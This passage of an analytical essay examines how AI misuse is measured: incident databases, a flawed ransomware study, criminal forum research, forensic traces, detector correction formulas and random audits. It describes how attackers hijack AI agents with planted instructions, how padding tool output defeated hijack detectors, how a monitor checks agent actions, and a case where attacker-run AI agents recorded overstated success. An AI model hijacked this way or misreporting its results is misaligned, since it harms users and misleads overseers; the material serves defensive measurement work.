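The last row is the most troubling because its lists look the same as those in the first. Careful adversaries who run private models and pick victims who won't complain may never appear in any list, and the method estimates only the incidents that could have appeared. A third list would help detect some kinds of dependence between lists, but it wouldn't help with incidents that could not appear in any of the three.

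The AIID and the OECD's monitor both draw on newspapers, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources probably overlap substantially, which would make the capture-recapture estimate too low. *Whose Risks Count?* merged the databases using a language model instructed to keep records apart when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for building a collection, but in capture-recapture every missed match raises the estimate. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel.

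To look for signs of adaptation, an analyst can split the incidents into two groups. In the first, both databases had a fair chance to record the incident before either published anything. In the second, one database published the incident well before the other could have found it. If the overlap between the databases is much lower in the second group, adversaries may be removing evidence after publication. Lists from different kinds of source, such as a news database and a bank's fraud files, would make a better pair, but they would still miss adversaries who fool both.

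### What a database can still support

A single verified case is enough to show that something has happened, whatever the adversary wanted people to think, but the claim can't go beyond what the case shows. PromptLock shows that a language model can run a ransomware attack under test conditions, but it isn't evidence of whether criminals have done so.

Databases also show what kinds of misuse exist. A bank that has planned only for fake emails can learn from a database that criminals also clone voices. Databases are much less reliable for judging how common each kind is. Deepfakes make up about a quarter of the AIID (296 of some 1,200 incidents in the autumn of 2025), but they need an audience, so they are more likely to be reported than AI-written malware, which usually works best unnoticed. A kind of misuse with no entries may be rare, or the people doing it may be good at hiding it.

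The third use of incident databases is to set a lower bound on harm. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded harm as this bound and argue that underreporting is so severe that the bound probably holds even if a database counts some incidents twice. That seems right for common kinds of misuse. It is riskier for rare ones, where a single hoax or misread article can put the bound above the true figure, so analysts should check each entry before relying on the total.

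Even a valid lower bound can be very low. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AIID for deepfake investment scams in the United States, it found 21 entries for 2025. Some entries described one victim and others a whole campaign, so the model estimated between 23 and 970,166 victims. Only the 23 can serve as a lower bound. The FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI in the same year, roughly 190 times that number, although some of these may not have involved deepfakes.

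A minimum count, like other counts, is a poor guide to trends. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether deepfake investment scams and AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were getting worse relative to people's exposure to them. They labelled both "unclassifiable" because attackers "declare nothing" and their failed attempts go unreported.

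## Checking studies of the harm AI has added

Studies of added harm tend to treat three claims as one: that adversaries used AI, that AI changed the outcome, and that total harm rose. Suppose criminal gangs carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks in a year, locking or stealing organisations' data and demanding payment. They use AI in 300 of them, mostly to write emails, and 200 of those victims would have fallen for an email written without AI. AI changed the outcome in the other 100. But the gangs have to negotiate with every victim, and if they only have staff for 1,000 negotiations a year, those 100 victims took the place of 100 others and AI added nothing to the total.

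The first claim needs evidence from individual attacks, such as an AI company's logs or the attacker's own computer. The second needs a comparison with similar attacks by people who didn't use AI, which is difficult because the gangs that adopt AI early may already be more skilled. The third needs totals counted the same way before and after, and evidence that rules out other causes, such as a large new gang.

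### The 80% ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of its authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a security company. The researchers listed groups they believed used AI and counted all of those groups' attacks, without looking for AI in the attacks themselves. LockBit alone accounted for 815 of them.

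Even the list was poorly supported. For four of the eight groups, the reference is to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that CISA had never mentioned AI. Only two of the eight references have AI in their titles. One is a prediction that the Akira gang would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is weak evidence for labelling 314 attacks from 2024 as AI-driven. The other concerns Funksec, which carried out 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total.

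The total is wrong too. Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware attacks, but it is exactly the number of 2024 attacks in a later table that covers only ten groups. Eight of the ten are the supposed AI users, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 attacks. If other gangs had carried out another 2,000, the eight groups' share would have been 47%.

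Beaumont called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), and noted that the study described Emotet, malware that disappeared years ago, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, objected that the study counted a group as an AI user if it used AI for any purpose, and never explained how it established that use. The study also seems to confuse AI with automation, since its examples of AI-powered attacks include WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017 that spread by themselves.

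The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. The paper attributed the attacks to groups that use AI. According to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an MIT Sloan blog post turned this into "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks.

After the criticism, MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Techzine reports that MIT Sloan also gave the blog post a more neutral title, and that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, the company funding the collaboration. Siegel promised a new version as soon as possible, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026.

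Siegel defended the paper's main points, including that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. The second point is fair, but the data don't support the first. The same method gives 82% for the 2023 attacks in the same table, slightly more than for 2024. The method couldn't have detected a rise in AI use, because it counts a group on the list as an AI user in every year.

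No adversary had to do anything to cause this error, but adversaries could still gain from it. Ransomware gangs make money by frightening people, and a university had described them as more advanced than they were. Defenders may also spend money in the wrong place. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that incident data still point to misused credentials and unpatched devices, and a company that buys AI defences instead of fixing those is easier to attack. A falsely high figure also distorts later comparisons. If a careful study next year found AI in 20% of attacks, AI use would seem to have fallen, even if it had doubled.

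All this is inference, since nobody has shown that a gang benefited. It is easier to show that labelling whole groups leaves the count open to manipulation. One LockBit member's boast about AI could add 815 attacks to the count and 29 percentage points to the share, while a gang that used AI in every attack but kept quiet would add none.

### The deepfakes people expected

A study with weak data can still reach a sound conclusion if it claims less. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Shaina Raza compares the deepfakes that researchers prepared for with the ones that did harm. Of 389 papers from 2017 to 2025 that each dealt with detecting a specific kind of deepfake, 276 (71%) were about fake videos of public figures. Only one focused mainly on sexual images that people make of classmates or acquaintances without their consent.

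To find where most of the harm came from, Raza used five sources: the FBI's annual reports on internet crime, the Internet Watch Foundation's monitoring of child sexual abuse imagery, the AI Incident Database, academic surveys of victims, and prominent cases in the news. They suggest that most of it came from child sexual abuse imagery and from scams, such as calls in which a cloned voice asks a relative for money. Raza found no documented case of a fake video changing the result of a national election in 2024.

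Raza describes all five sources as incomplete and prone to reporting bias, and claims to show only the "direction and approximate magnitude" of the harm. The direction seems right, because filling the known gaps would strengthen it. Images shared in encrypted chats often go uncounted, and voice scams can be recorded simply as fraud, so the real harm to private people is probably larger than the recorded harm.

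The size of the added harm is less certain. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. If it had become ten times better at finding them, the true rise would be about 26-fold instead of 260-fold, which is still very large. Raza also puts reported losses from fraud with synthetic media in the billions of dollars. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) gives the FBI's 2025 figure for all AI-related complaints as just over $893 million, which is hard to reconcile with Raza's estimate.

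Raza gives three replies to the objection that researchers' preparations prevented an election deepfake disaster. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught most of the fakes that circulated. Platforms' reports don't document wide use of deepfake detectors. And nobody has published a record of fakes that detectors suppressed and that would otherwise have caused the disaster.

The first two replies are good evidence that detectors caught little. The third depends on evidence that deterrence wouldn't leave. If a propagandist read about video detectors and forged an audio recording instead, there would be no video to suppress. Some such displacement is possible, since the best-known candidate for a deepfake that swayed an election, in Slovakia in 2023, was audio. But displacement can't explain much of the harm that Raza found, because a teenager who makes sexual images of a classmate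 wouldn't otherwise have faked a president's speech.

### What criminals say to each other

Researchers can study AI misuse without relying on victims to notice it by reading criminals' conversations. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025. They found "experimental curiosity" and a good deal of doubt. Forum members complained that AI wrote unreliable code and worried that AI companies passed information to the police. They seemed to see more promise in scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) than in malware.

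*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a much larger study from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, reaches a similar conclusion with later data. The researchers collected 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later extended the collection to July 2026. They found that AI had done little to help novices become hackers, and that novices still mostly relied on ready-made scripts. AI was more useful for running social media bots, filling spam websites and conducting romance scams.

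From January 2026, the use of Claude for programming spread quickly on these forums, though mostly for ordinary coding. By then using AI was standard, and people often announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims because lonely people could now talk to chatbots themselves. So there is strong evidence that criminals use AI, but only weak evidence that it has raised the total harm on these forums.

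Keyword counts give a more dramatic picture. DIGIT reports that the security company Group-IB found a 371% rise in dark web forum posts with AI keywords since 2019. Such a count includes advertisements, complaints, news stories and people asking where to get free access. Sellers have an obvious reason to mention AI. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products in 50 threads, but only six came up more than twice. Some forum members dismissed the products as scams or as ordinary chatbots with their restrictions bypassed. A seller on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied said much the same about its own product and blamed the media for the hype. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attack tool's advertisement that mentioned Claude partly to look modern.

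Press coverage can also create some of the talk on forums. A member of one Russian forum in Dupont and colleagues' study had read about GhostGPT "everywhere" and was still trying to find out if it existed. Other posts may come from undercover security analysts, who have to keep posting to maintain their cover.

The way researchers pick threads also affects what their studies can show. Hughes and colleagues had a language model select threads about AI-assisted coding. These threads were longer and more relevant than average, but on their own they gave a "wholly misleading" picture, since random samples showed that other uses were far more common. Dupont and colleagues also started with an automated search, and kept about 1% of the 12,707 threads it returned. Their study is therefore a good source on the arguments criminals have about AI, but a poor basis for estimating how many criminals use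 it.

Forum talk can also understate AI use. Anyone with a profitable method has a reason to keep it private, and criminals who learn that researchers read a forum can move to closed groups. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had brought large gains, people would be selling tools and guides based on it, as they have with earlier innovations. This argument is persuasive for the small-time criminals who fill open forums, but much less so for ransomware gangs or state hackers, who can use a good method without selling it. Dupont and colleagues included some invitation-only forums and found doubts about AI there too, but members of those forums also know that analysts are watching.

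A decline in discussion is hard to interpret because it can follow either success or failure. Threads about generating articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the method worked and people no longer needed to discuss it. Discussion of specialized criminal chatbots has also declined since early 2024, but those products had mostly disappointed their users.

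Where people discuss AI can also mislead researchers. Sundriyal and colleagues studied nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large dark web forum, with about 373,000 posts and comments. They found that 62% of the AI content was in the hacking community, which produced about 17% of all posts and comments. The communities for attacking banks and laundering money had almost none, and they conclude that AI has left these stages of fraud largely untouched. That may be true, but money launderers may also be less interested in discussing software. Hughes and colleagues found that AI was most useful in bot-running and romance scams, so the amount of technical discussion isn't a reliable guide to where AI helps.

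Forum studies may become harder to trust if the police follow the advice of Dupont and colleagues, who suggest flooding criminal markets with fake AI products and planting stories about people caught because they used AI. This might slow adoption, but a researcher who later found widespread distrust of AI on the forums could be measuring the effects of the police campaign.

### What an attack leaves behind

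Forensic investigators can avoid some of these problems because they examine attacks directly, but much of the AI use happens before an attack begins. If a criminal asks a chatbot for a convincing email, the victim receives only the email. The same goes for malware. In a case from May 2026, Sophos found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents on a rogue device inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malware and tested it against several security products, producing nearly 80 modules in days instead of weeks. Sophos could prove this because the attacker had left the whole development setup on a device its analysts could examine. It found no AI in the finished malware, so another victim of the same attacker might have seen no sign that AI was involved.

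The agents' own records needed checking too. The agents recorded near-universal success against the security products, but Sophos' analysts did not think the evidence fully supported that claim. A team that recovered only those records might have overstated how much AI helped.

Malware that uses a model during an attack is easier to spot. LameHug, which Ukraine's cyber response team links with moderate confidence to a Russian state group, used a hosted open-weight model to write commands for each computer it infected. Traffic to the AI service revealed it. An attacker could avoid that traffic by running a small model on the victim's machine, although Sophos cites an assessment in which the security company Recorded Future found no confirmed examples of malware doing this.

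Attackers can remove other signs of AI use as well. On the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, coders claimed to recognise AI-written code by its style, and since January 2026 people have offered to remove the watermarks that AI companies put in images. A programmer can rewrite telltale comments. Attackers can also fake signs of AI use, though nobody knows how often they do. A seller might add chatbot-style comments to old malware to charge more for it, and a skilled state group might add them to pass for an amateur with a chatbot.

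Removing signs of AI use lowers the minimum that investigators can report, while faking signs can push it above the true figure, as hoaxes can in an incident database. Suppose investigators examine 400 attacks, of which 200 used AI, and a recognisable sign survives in one in ten of those 200. They confirm 20 cases and can truthfully report that at least 5% of attacks used AI. If half of the attackers who left signs learn to remove them, the figure falls to 2.5%, which is still a correct minimum but looks like a decline in AI use. If instead only 10 of the 400 attacks used AI and sellers had planted signs in 15 others, a report of "at least 15" would be too high.

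Sophos thinks the true share of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove. A company could show how much AI use it might have missed by sorting its cases into those where it confirmed AI use, those where it had enough evidence to rule it out, and those where it couldn't tell. It could also report in how many cases it obtained the attacker's own files, because without them, finding no sign of AI is only weak evidence that the attacker didn't use it.

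## Estimating how common misuse is with a known detector

Someone who counts news stories or forum posts can seldom tell how much misuse those sources leave out. But a company with its own detector can test it on cases where the company already knows the answer, then correct its count for the detector's mistakes. Epidemiologists make the same correction for imperfect medical tests, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

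The share of activity that a detector flags has two parts, the misuse it catches and the legitimate activity it wrongly marks:

flagged share = detection rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose 10% of the accounts on a service misuse AI, and the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 8% + 0.9% = 8.9% of all accounts. The formula gives (8.9 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1) = 10%, which is the correct share.

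The company then publishes a description of the detector. A year later 15% of accounts misuse AI, but many of their owners have learned what to avoid, so the detection rate has fallen to 40%. The detector now flags 6% + 0.85% = 6.85% of accounts. An analyst who still assumes a detection rate of 80% gets 5.85 ÷ 79, or 7.4%, and reports that misuse has fallen by a quarter, although it has risen by half. With the current detection rate of 40%, the same formula gives 5.85 ÷ 39, or 15%.

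| Assumed detection rate | Estimated prevalence when the detector flags 6.85% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 20% | 31% |

If the formula gives an answer below 0% or above 100%, at least one of the rates is wrong. This check seldom catches adaptation. In the example, any flagged share from 1% to 80% gives a possible answer, so 6.85% passes the check. The flagged share would drop below 1% only if the detector had become less likely to flag misuse than to flag legitimate activity.

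### Where the two rates come from

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to rapid HIV tests of pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%.

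The estimate's standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be near zero or well above 5%. Most of that uncertainty comes from having tested only 32 uninfected people. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the test had wrongly flagged none of them, and negative if it had flagged two. A company that has tested its detector on thousands of scams but only a few hundred legitimate messages may have the same problem.

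Edwards and colleagues stress that the rates must be "transportable", meaning that they also hold for the people in the main study. This assumption is fairly safe for HIV, because infected people gain nothing by evading detection, but much less safe for misuse. To compare two groups of patients, they apply the formula to each group with its own rates, unless there is reason to think the rates are equal. An analyst can treat the months before and after a publication as two such groups.

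The false-positive rate can change too, because honest people also read about detectors. If a company announces that a word looks suspicious, some people who have always used it will stop. In the example, if the false-positive rate had also halved, to 0.5%, the analyst using the old rates would have estimated 6.9% instead of 7.4%.

### The words that gave ChatGPT away

The best-documented case of a signal that weakened after publication comes from academic writing. In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Geng and Trotta (2024) had a ChatGPT model revise 10,000 abstracts posted on arXiv, a website for sharing papers, before ChatGPT existed. In the computer science abstracts, "significant" became twice as common, while "is" fell by 14% and "are" by 17%. The frequencies of these words in real abstracts changed in the same directions during 2023. From the changes in many such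 words, they estimated that about 35% of recent computer science abstracts were in ChatGPT's style.

Their method resembles the correction above. If revision by ChatGPT doubles the frequency of a word, and the word has become a third more common in real abstracts, then ChatGPT has probably revised about a third of them. The doubling corresponds to the detection rate. If people start deleting the word after ChatGPT adds it, the estimate will be too low.

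In March and April 2024, several papers named words that ChatGPT overuses. One, on peer reviews, listed "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate", among others, and another, on research papers, listed "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing". *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked word frequencies in nearly 1.3 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. The listed words began to appear less often in April 2024, as did "delve", probably the best-known word that ChatGPT overuses. The frequency of "significant" and "additionally" kept rising, and that of "is" and "are" kept falling.

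They had pointed out several of those other words themselves in April 2024, but fewer people noticed. When they counted citations, their paper had 11, compared with 87 for the paper on peer reviews and 58 for the one on research papers. They conclude that some researchers still use AI but remove the words that now have a bad reputation.

### Did the writers change, or the model?

Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) had also noticed the decline of "delve", and thought the likely cause was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. If new models use the word less, it will become rarer even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Geng and Trotta reply that the drop began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. "Delve" was most common from January to March and was already falling in April.

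The reply is convincing about the start of the decline but can't explain the rest, because from May onwards both causes would have made the words less common. Evidence about the models is mixed. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) compared abstracts written by GPT-3.5 and by GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the new model. The rate of "delve" only fell from 19 to 18 per million words, but "showcases" fell from 29 to 4. A new model could therefore explain the 2024 decline of "showcases" more easily than that of "delve". According to *Beyond Via* (2026), even newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate".

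Spoken language doesn't settle the question either. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that "delve" became more common in unscripted podcast conversation after ChatGPT's release and then fell back. The decline began at about the time GPT-4o became free to use, which was also when the public was learning to associate the word with AI.

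Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles published by MDPI. The share containing "delve" rose from 0.5% in 2022 to 4.9% in 2024, then fell to 2.1% in 2025. The share containing "underscore" rose from 0.7% to 11.7% and then to 21.0%. Researchers had named both words as signs of AI, so that reputation alone can't explain why "delve" declined. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, suggest that authors keep "underscore" because it sounds appropriate in a paper and replace "delve" because it doesn't.

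*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) studied 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference. Eleven of 17 marker words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but not all of them declined afterwards. The researchers think this fits a change of model better than deliberate avoidance. But we should also expect an uneven decline if authors avoid only the words they have heard about. Seven of the 11 words fell below their level before ChatGPT. If newer models had merely stopped overusing these words, the words would have returned to their old levels, so either the newer models use them less than people did, or people now avoid them.

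Authors probably started the decline in "delve" in spring 2024, and newer models probably account for part of the later decline. Whatever the cause, an analyst who uses "delve" to estimate AI use needs a new detection rate. The cause matters more to someone deciding whether to publish a list of words, because if newer models were responsible, the signal would have faded even without a published list.

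### What carries over from academics to criminals

Many of these authors use AI to translate or polish their English, which is often legitimate. Unlike criminals, most of them risk no more than embarrassment over a word like "delve". Removing the word also takes almost no effort. Geng and Trotta added one sentence to a prompt telling GPT-4o mini to avoid four of the listed words, and those words became less common but did not disappear.

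We can therefore infer little about fraudsters or hackers from the size and speed of the drop. A scammer whose victims don't mind "delve" has no reason to remove it, but one whose messages are blocked by a filter has a stronger reason to change the wording than any academic. The hackers in the Contagious Interview campaign read about their own websites and mostly changed nothing. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and records on AI in scholarly publishing, and found much less direct evidence of adaptation after a new policy than of the policies themselves. They count behaviour as evasion only if it responds to a control. Nobody had banned "delve", so academics dropping the word is a looser example of adaptation than a scammer rewording a message to pass a filter.

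Two points do carry over. A signal can weaken within weeks if it is well known and easy to change, and it can weaken while the activity behind it keeps growing. Criminals also depend on models that other people update, so a new release can make an existing detector miss their messages even if none of them has read about the detector.

### How a detector can increase the use of AI

So far the detector has changed only how well people hide their AI use, but it can also change how much they use AI. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) extends strategic classification to cover this choice. In its model, a writer decides how much of a text to leave to AI and how much to edit afterwards. The detector measures one feature of the text, such as the number of words typical of AI, and flags anything above a threshold. The writer wants a good text but would rather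 not be flagged, spend time writing, or edit.

In an invented example, a detector backfires by making an AI draft the writer's better option. The writer's own draft contains 4 stylistic quirks and the AI draft contains 10, and the writer loses one point for each quirk left in the text. The AI draft's better arguments are worth 2 points, and writing without AI takes time worth 3 points. The detector flags any text with more than 2 quirks, and a flagged writer loses 5 points. Removing the excess quirks takes effort worth 5 points for the writer's own draft and 9 for the AI draft. The AI draft has four times as many excess quirks but takes less than twice the effort, because the writer has to go through the whole text either way.

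| | Quirks left in | Writing time | Editing | Better arguments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, own draft | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| No detector, AI draft | 10 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| Detector, own draft | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Detector, AI draft | 2 | 0 | 9 | −2 | 9 |

Without the detector, the writer works alone because the AI draft has too many quirks. With it, the writer has to clean up either draft, so the AI loses its main disadvantage and the writer uses it for its better arguments and the time it saves. (Submitting either draft unedited would cost at least 12.) A harsher penalty wouldn't help, since the writer is already avoiding the flag. In this example, the problem arises because the detector also flags the writer's own draft.

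Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that under some conditions a detector can't raise anybody's use of AI. One is that people can't edit the text, so they can avoid a flag only by using less AI. Another is that the detector looks for a feature that makes the text better, such as polish, though people might then add typing errors on purpose.

Text can get worse even when AI use falls. Suppose another writer can't easily edit, the detector's threshold is 6 quirks, and the AI's arguments are worth 9 points more than the writer's. If a quirk-free text with the writer's own arguments scores 20, the AI draft scores 20 + 9 − 10 = 19, because it loses 10 points for quirks. To avoid the detector, the writer leaves only a third of the work to AI. The text then has only 6 quirks, but it gets only a third of the extra points for arguments, so its score drops to 20 + 3 − 6 = 17.

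The model's most useful result for measuring misuse is that access to AI never lowers the level of the detected feature and a detector never raises it. A fall in the use of "delve" after publication is therefore compatible with either more or less AI use, and with better or worse writing. If the text is a scam, worse writing may be good, since fewer people will fall for it. However, the model assumes that everybody knows the exact threshold, which few scammers do.

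Jagadeesan and colleagues then looked for the predicted rise and fall in real abstracts. They sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts for each month from 2013 to 2025 and divided most of the period into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window they picked the 100 words whose frequency had changed most surprisingly between the first and second years. A language model sorted these into words about research topics, such as "pandemic", and style words, such as "notably". A word counted as rising and falling if its frequency reached at least 1.5 times its starting value, ended at least 5% below its peak, and didn't change direction too often.

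In the window from October 2022 to September 2025, an average of 26.4 style words rose and then fell in use, compared with at most 0.6 in any earlier window. An average of 9.2 topic words did the same, which was within the range of earlier windows, so the change was specific to style. The result held when the researchers changed the cut-offs or used a different model to sort the words. They make no claim about the cause and mention newer models as an alternative explanation.

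Their example list of words that rose and then fell includes "significant" and "additionally", which were still rising in Geng and Trotta's data at the end of 2024. A finish 5% below the peak is a small fall, and the list comes from one of five samples, but it suggests that the less publicised words also began to decline, only later. Either writers eventually noticed these words or the models changed.

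### When misuse is rare

In the example of the company's emails, about two flags in five were wrong even though the false-positive rate was only 1%, because scams were rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads.

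One of their detectors had a ranking score of 0.879, meaning it scores a random hijacked session higher than a random legitimate one about 88% of the time. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.2% of legitimate ones. The table applies those two rates to 100,000 sessions. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Hijacked share of sessions | Hijacked sessions caught | Legitimate sessions flagged | Precision |
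|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38,550 | 9,600 | 80% |
| 10% | 7,710 | 17,280 | 31% |
| 2% | 1,542 | 18,816 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 77 | 19,181 | 0.4% |

The ranking score is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common hijacking is. About half the sessions in the researchers' test were hijacked, and attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data in the eleven published evaluations they examined. When 2% of sessions are hijacked, which is closer to what a security team might see, the detector raises about 12 false alerts for every true one.

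Precision also depends on what the legitimate activity looks like. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", legitimate sessions chosen because they are easy to mistake for attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all the legitimate sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. If a service's honest customers start doing more unusual things, its false-positive rate will rise.

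The prevalence correction is also fragile when misuse is rare. The detector from the start of this section has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If only 0.1% of accounts misuse AI, it flags 1.08% of accounts, so reporting the flagged share as misuse would overstate it about elevenfold. The correction recovers the 0.1%, but only if the assumed false-positive rate is exactly right. If the true rate is 1.1%, the estimate more than doubles to 0.23%, and if it is 0.9%, the estimate falls slightly below zero.

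Adaptation then barely changes the flagged share, which falls from 1.08% to 1.04% if adversaries halve the detection rate. The company can avoid the false-positive problem by having investigators review every flag and dividing the number of confirmed cases by the detection rate. That is expensive when most flags are false, and it still requires an up-to-date estimate of the detection rate.

### Signals that are costly to change

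Attackers can change some signs of a hijacked agent as easily as they can reword a scam email. Several of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that the agent's tools returned. An attacker who plants instructions in that text can make it as long as they like. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut one detector's detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3%, and another's from 68.2% to zero. The researchers didn't check whether the padded attacks would still have worked, but padding is easy to try.

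They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, which shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. This signal is much harder to remove, because an attacker who wants an agent to send money can't avoid that action. Detectors trained on one collection of sessions did no better than chance on another, while the monitor had a ranking score of 0.930 there, though that score may be inflated because Meta had evaluated the monitor on the second collection. At 2% prevalence, the monitor's precision would still be only 9.6%, so most of its flags would be wrong.

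A signal can also last because nobody has noticed it. Geng and Trotta recommend tracking common words such as "is" across many documents, since few people think to avoid them. A group of words is also a more durable signal than a single word. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) followed 20 words that AI favours and found that their combined share of the words in arXiv abstracts rose from 0.24% in 2015 to 0.55% in 2025, even though some of the best-known ones became less common. The CHI study found that the shifts toward wider vocabulary and denser word choice, which "no one was trying to hide", did not reverse when the rise in marker words did. But such signals can't show that any particular text came from AI, and they last only while adversaries don't know or don't care about them.

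A signal that is hard for adversaries to change may well catch fewer cases, but that is often an acceptable tradeoff when estimating prevalence. The formula can correct for a detection rate of 40% if that rate is known and stable, but not for a rate that was 80% last year and is now unknown.

### How often to measure the detection rate again

The answer depends on how much error is acceptable and how fast the detection rate is falling. With the false-positive rate unchanged, an estimate made with an old detection rate is too low by this factor:

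estimate ÷ true prevalence = (current detection rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (old detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the detector that starts at 80%, an error of one-tenth means the detection rate has fallen to about 72%. If adversaries bring the rate down steadily from 80% to 40% over a year, it falls about 3.3 points a month and reaches 72% in under two and a half months, so the company should measure it every two months. If most adversaries react within weeks of a publication, that schedule is too slow. A sensible rule is to measure again a few weeks after publishing anything about the detector, after a major model release, and otherwise at an interval based on the fastest decline seen so far.

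Each measurement also needs enough known cases of misuse to detect a change in the detection rate. With 100 cases, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a fall to 72% could easily be chance. With 400 cases, the standard error is 2 points. The cases must come from somewhere other than the detector, such as a random audit. If a company tests the detector only on misuse that the detector found, the measured detection rate will always be 100%.

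Between measurements, the company can use a second, unpublished signal to notice when its detection rates are out of date. Suppose this signal catches 50% of misuse, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In the first year of the original example, it flags 5.9% of accounts, and the corrected estimate is 10%, the same as the published detector's. In the second year, it flags 8.35%, which gives an estimate of 15%, while the published detector, with its old rates, gives 7.4%. From this gap, the company can tell that at least one of the rates is out of date before anybody audits an account. If adversaries make a change that weakens both signals equally, such as moving to a new model with a different style, the two estimates will agree and both will be too low.

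## Sampling at random and giving a range for the rest

A random audit can catch an error that gets past both signals, because it doesn't depend on a detector. It also still works after the company publishes the method. A scammer who learns that the company reads one conversation in a hundred, chosen at random, doesn't learn which words to avoid. The scammer can lower the chance of selection by holding fewer conversations, but that usually means doing less harm. The company has to choose the conversations after they have ended. If it announced that it reads every conversation whose reference number ends in 00, adversaries would abandon those and start again.

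The audit assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they see it and that the sample covers the places where misuse happens. An adversary who can't control which conversations are sampled can still undermine the first assumption by splitting a fraud into a dozen requests that each look innocent, or the second by moving to a private model. Adversaries could also lower the measured prevalence by using software to hold pointless conversations. If 5,000 of a service's 10 million monthly conversations are misuse, prevalence is 0.05%, and adding 10 million of these would halve it. The company should therefore publish the estimated number of cases as well.

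### How many conversations to read

If reviewers read 100,000 of the 10 million conversations and the prevalence is 0.05%, they will find about 50 cases. Chance typically moves that count by about 7 either way (the square root of 50), and a 95% range extends about twice as far, from 36 to 64 cases. The company can therefore report a prevalence between 0.036% and 0.064%. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many conversations.

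This precision is enough to show roughly how common misuse is, but it is poor for spotting trends. If the next audit finds 60 cases, the rise could easily be due to chance. The count would have to reach about 72, a 44% rise, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The range accounts for chance in which conversations are sampled, but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly mark one innocent conversation in 2,000, they add about 50 false cases to the 50 real ones. A second reviewer can remove most of these false cases by rereading only the 100 marked conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find because they are among the other 99,900.

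### Looking harder where misuse is likely

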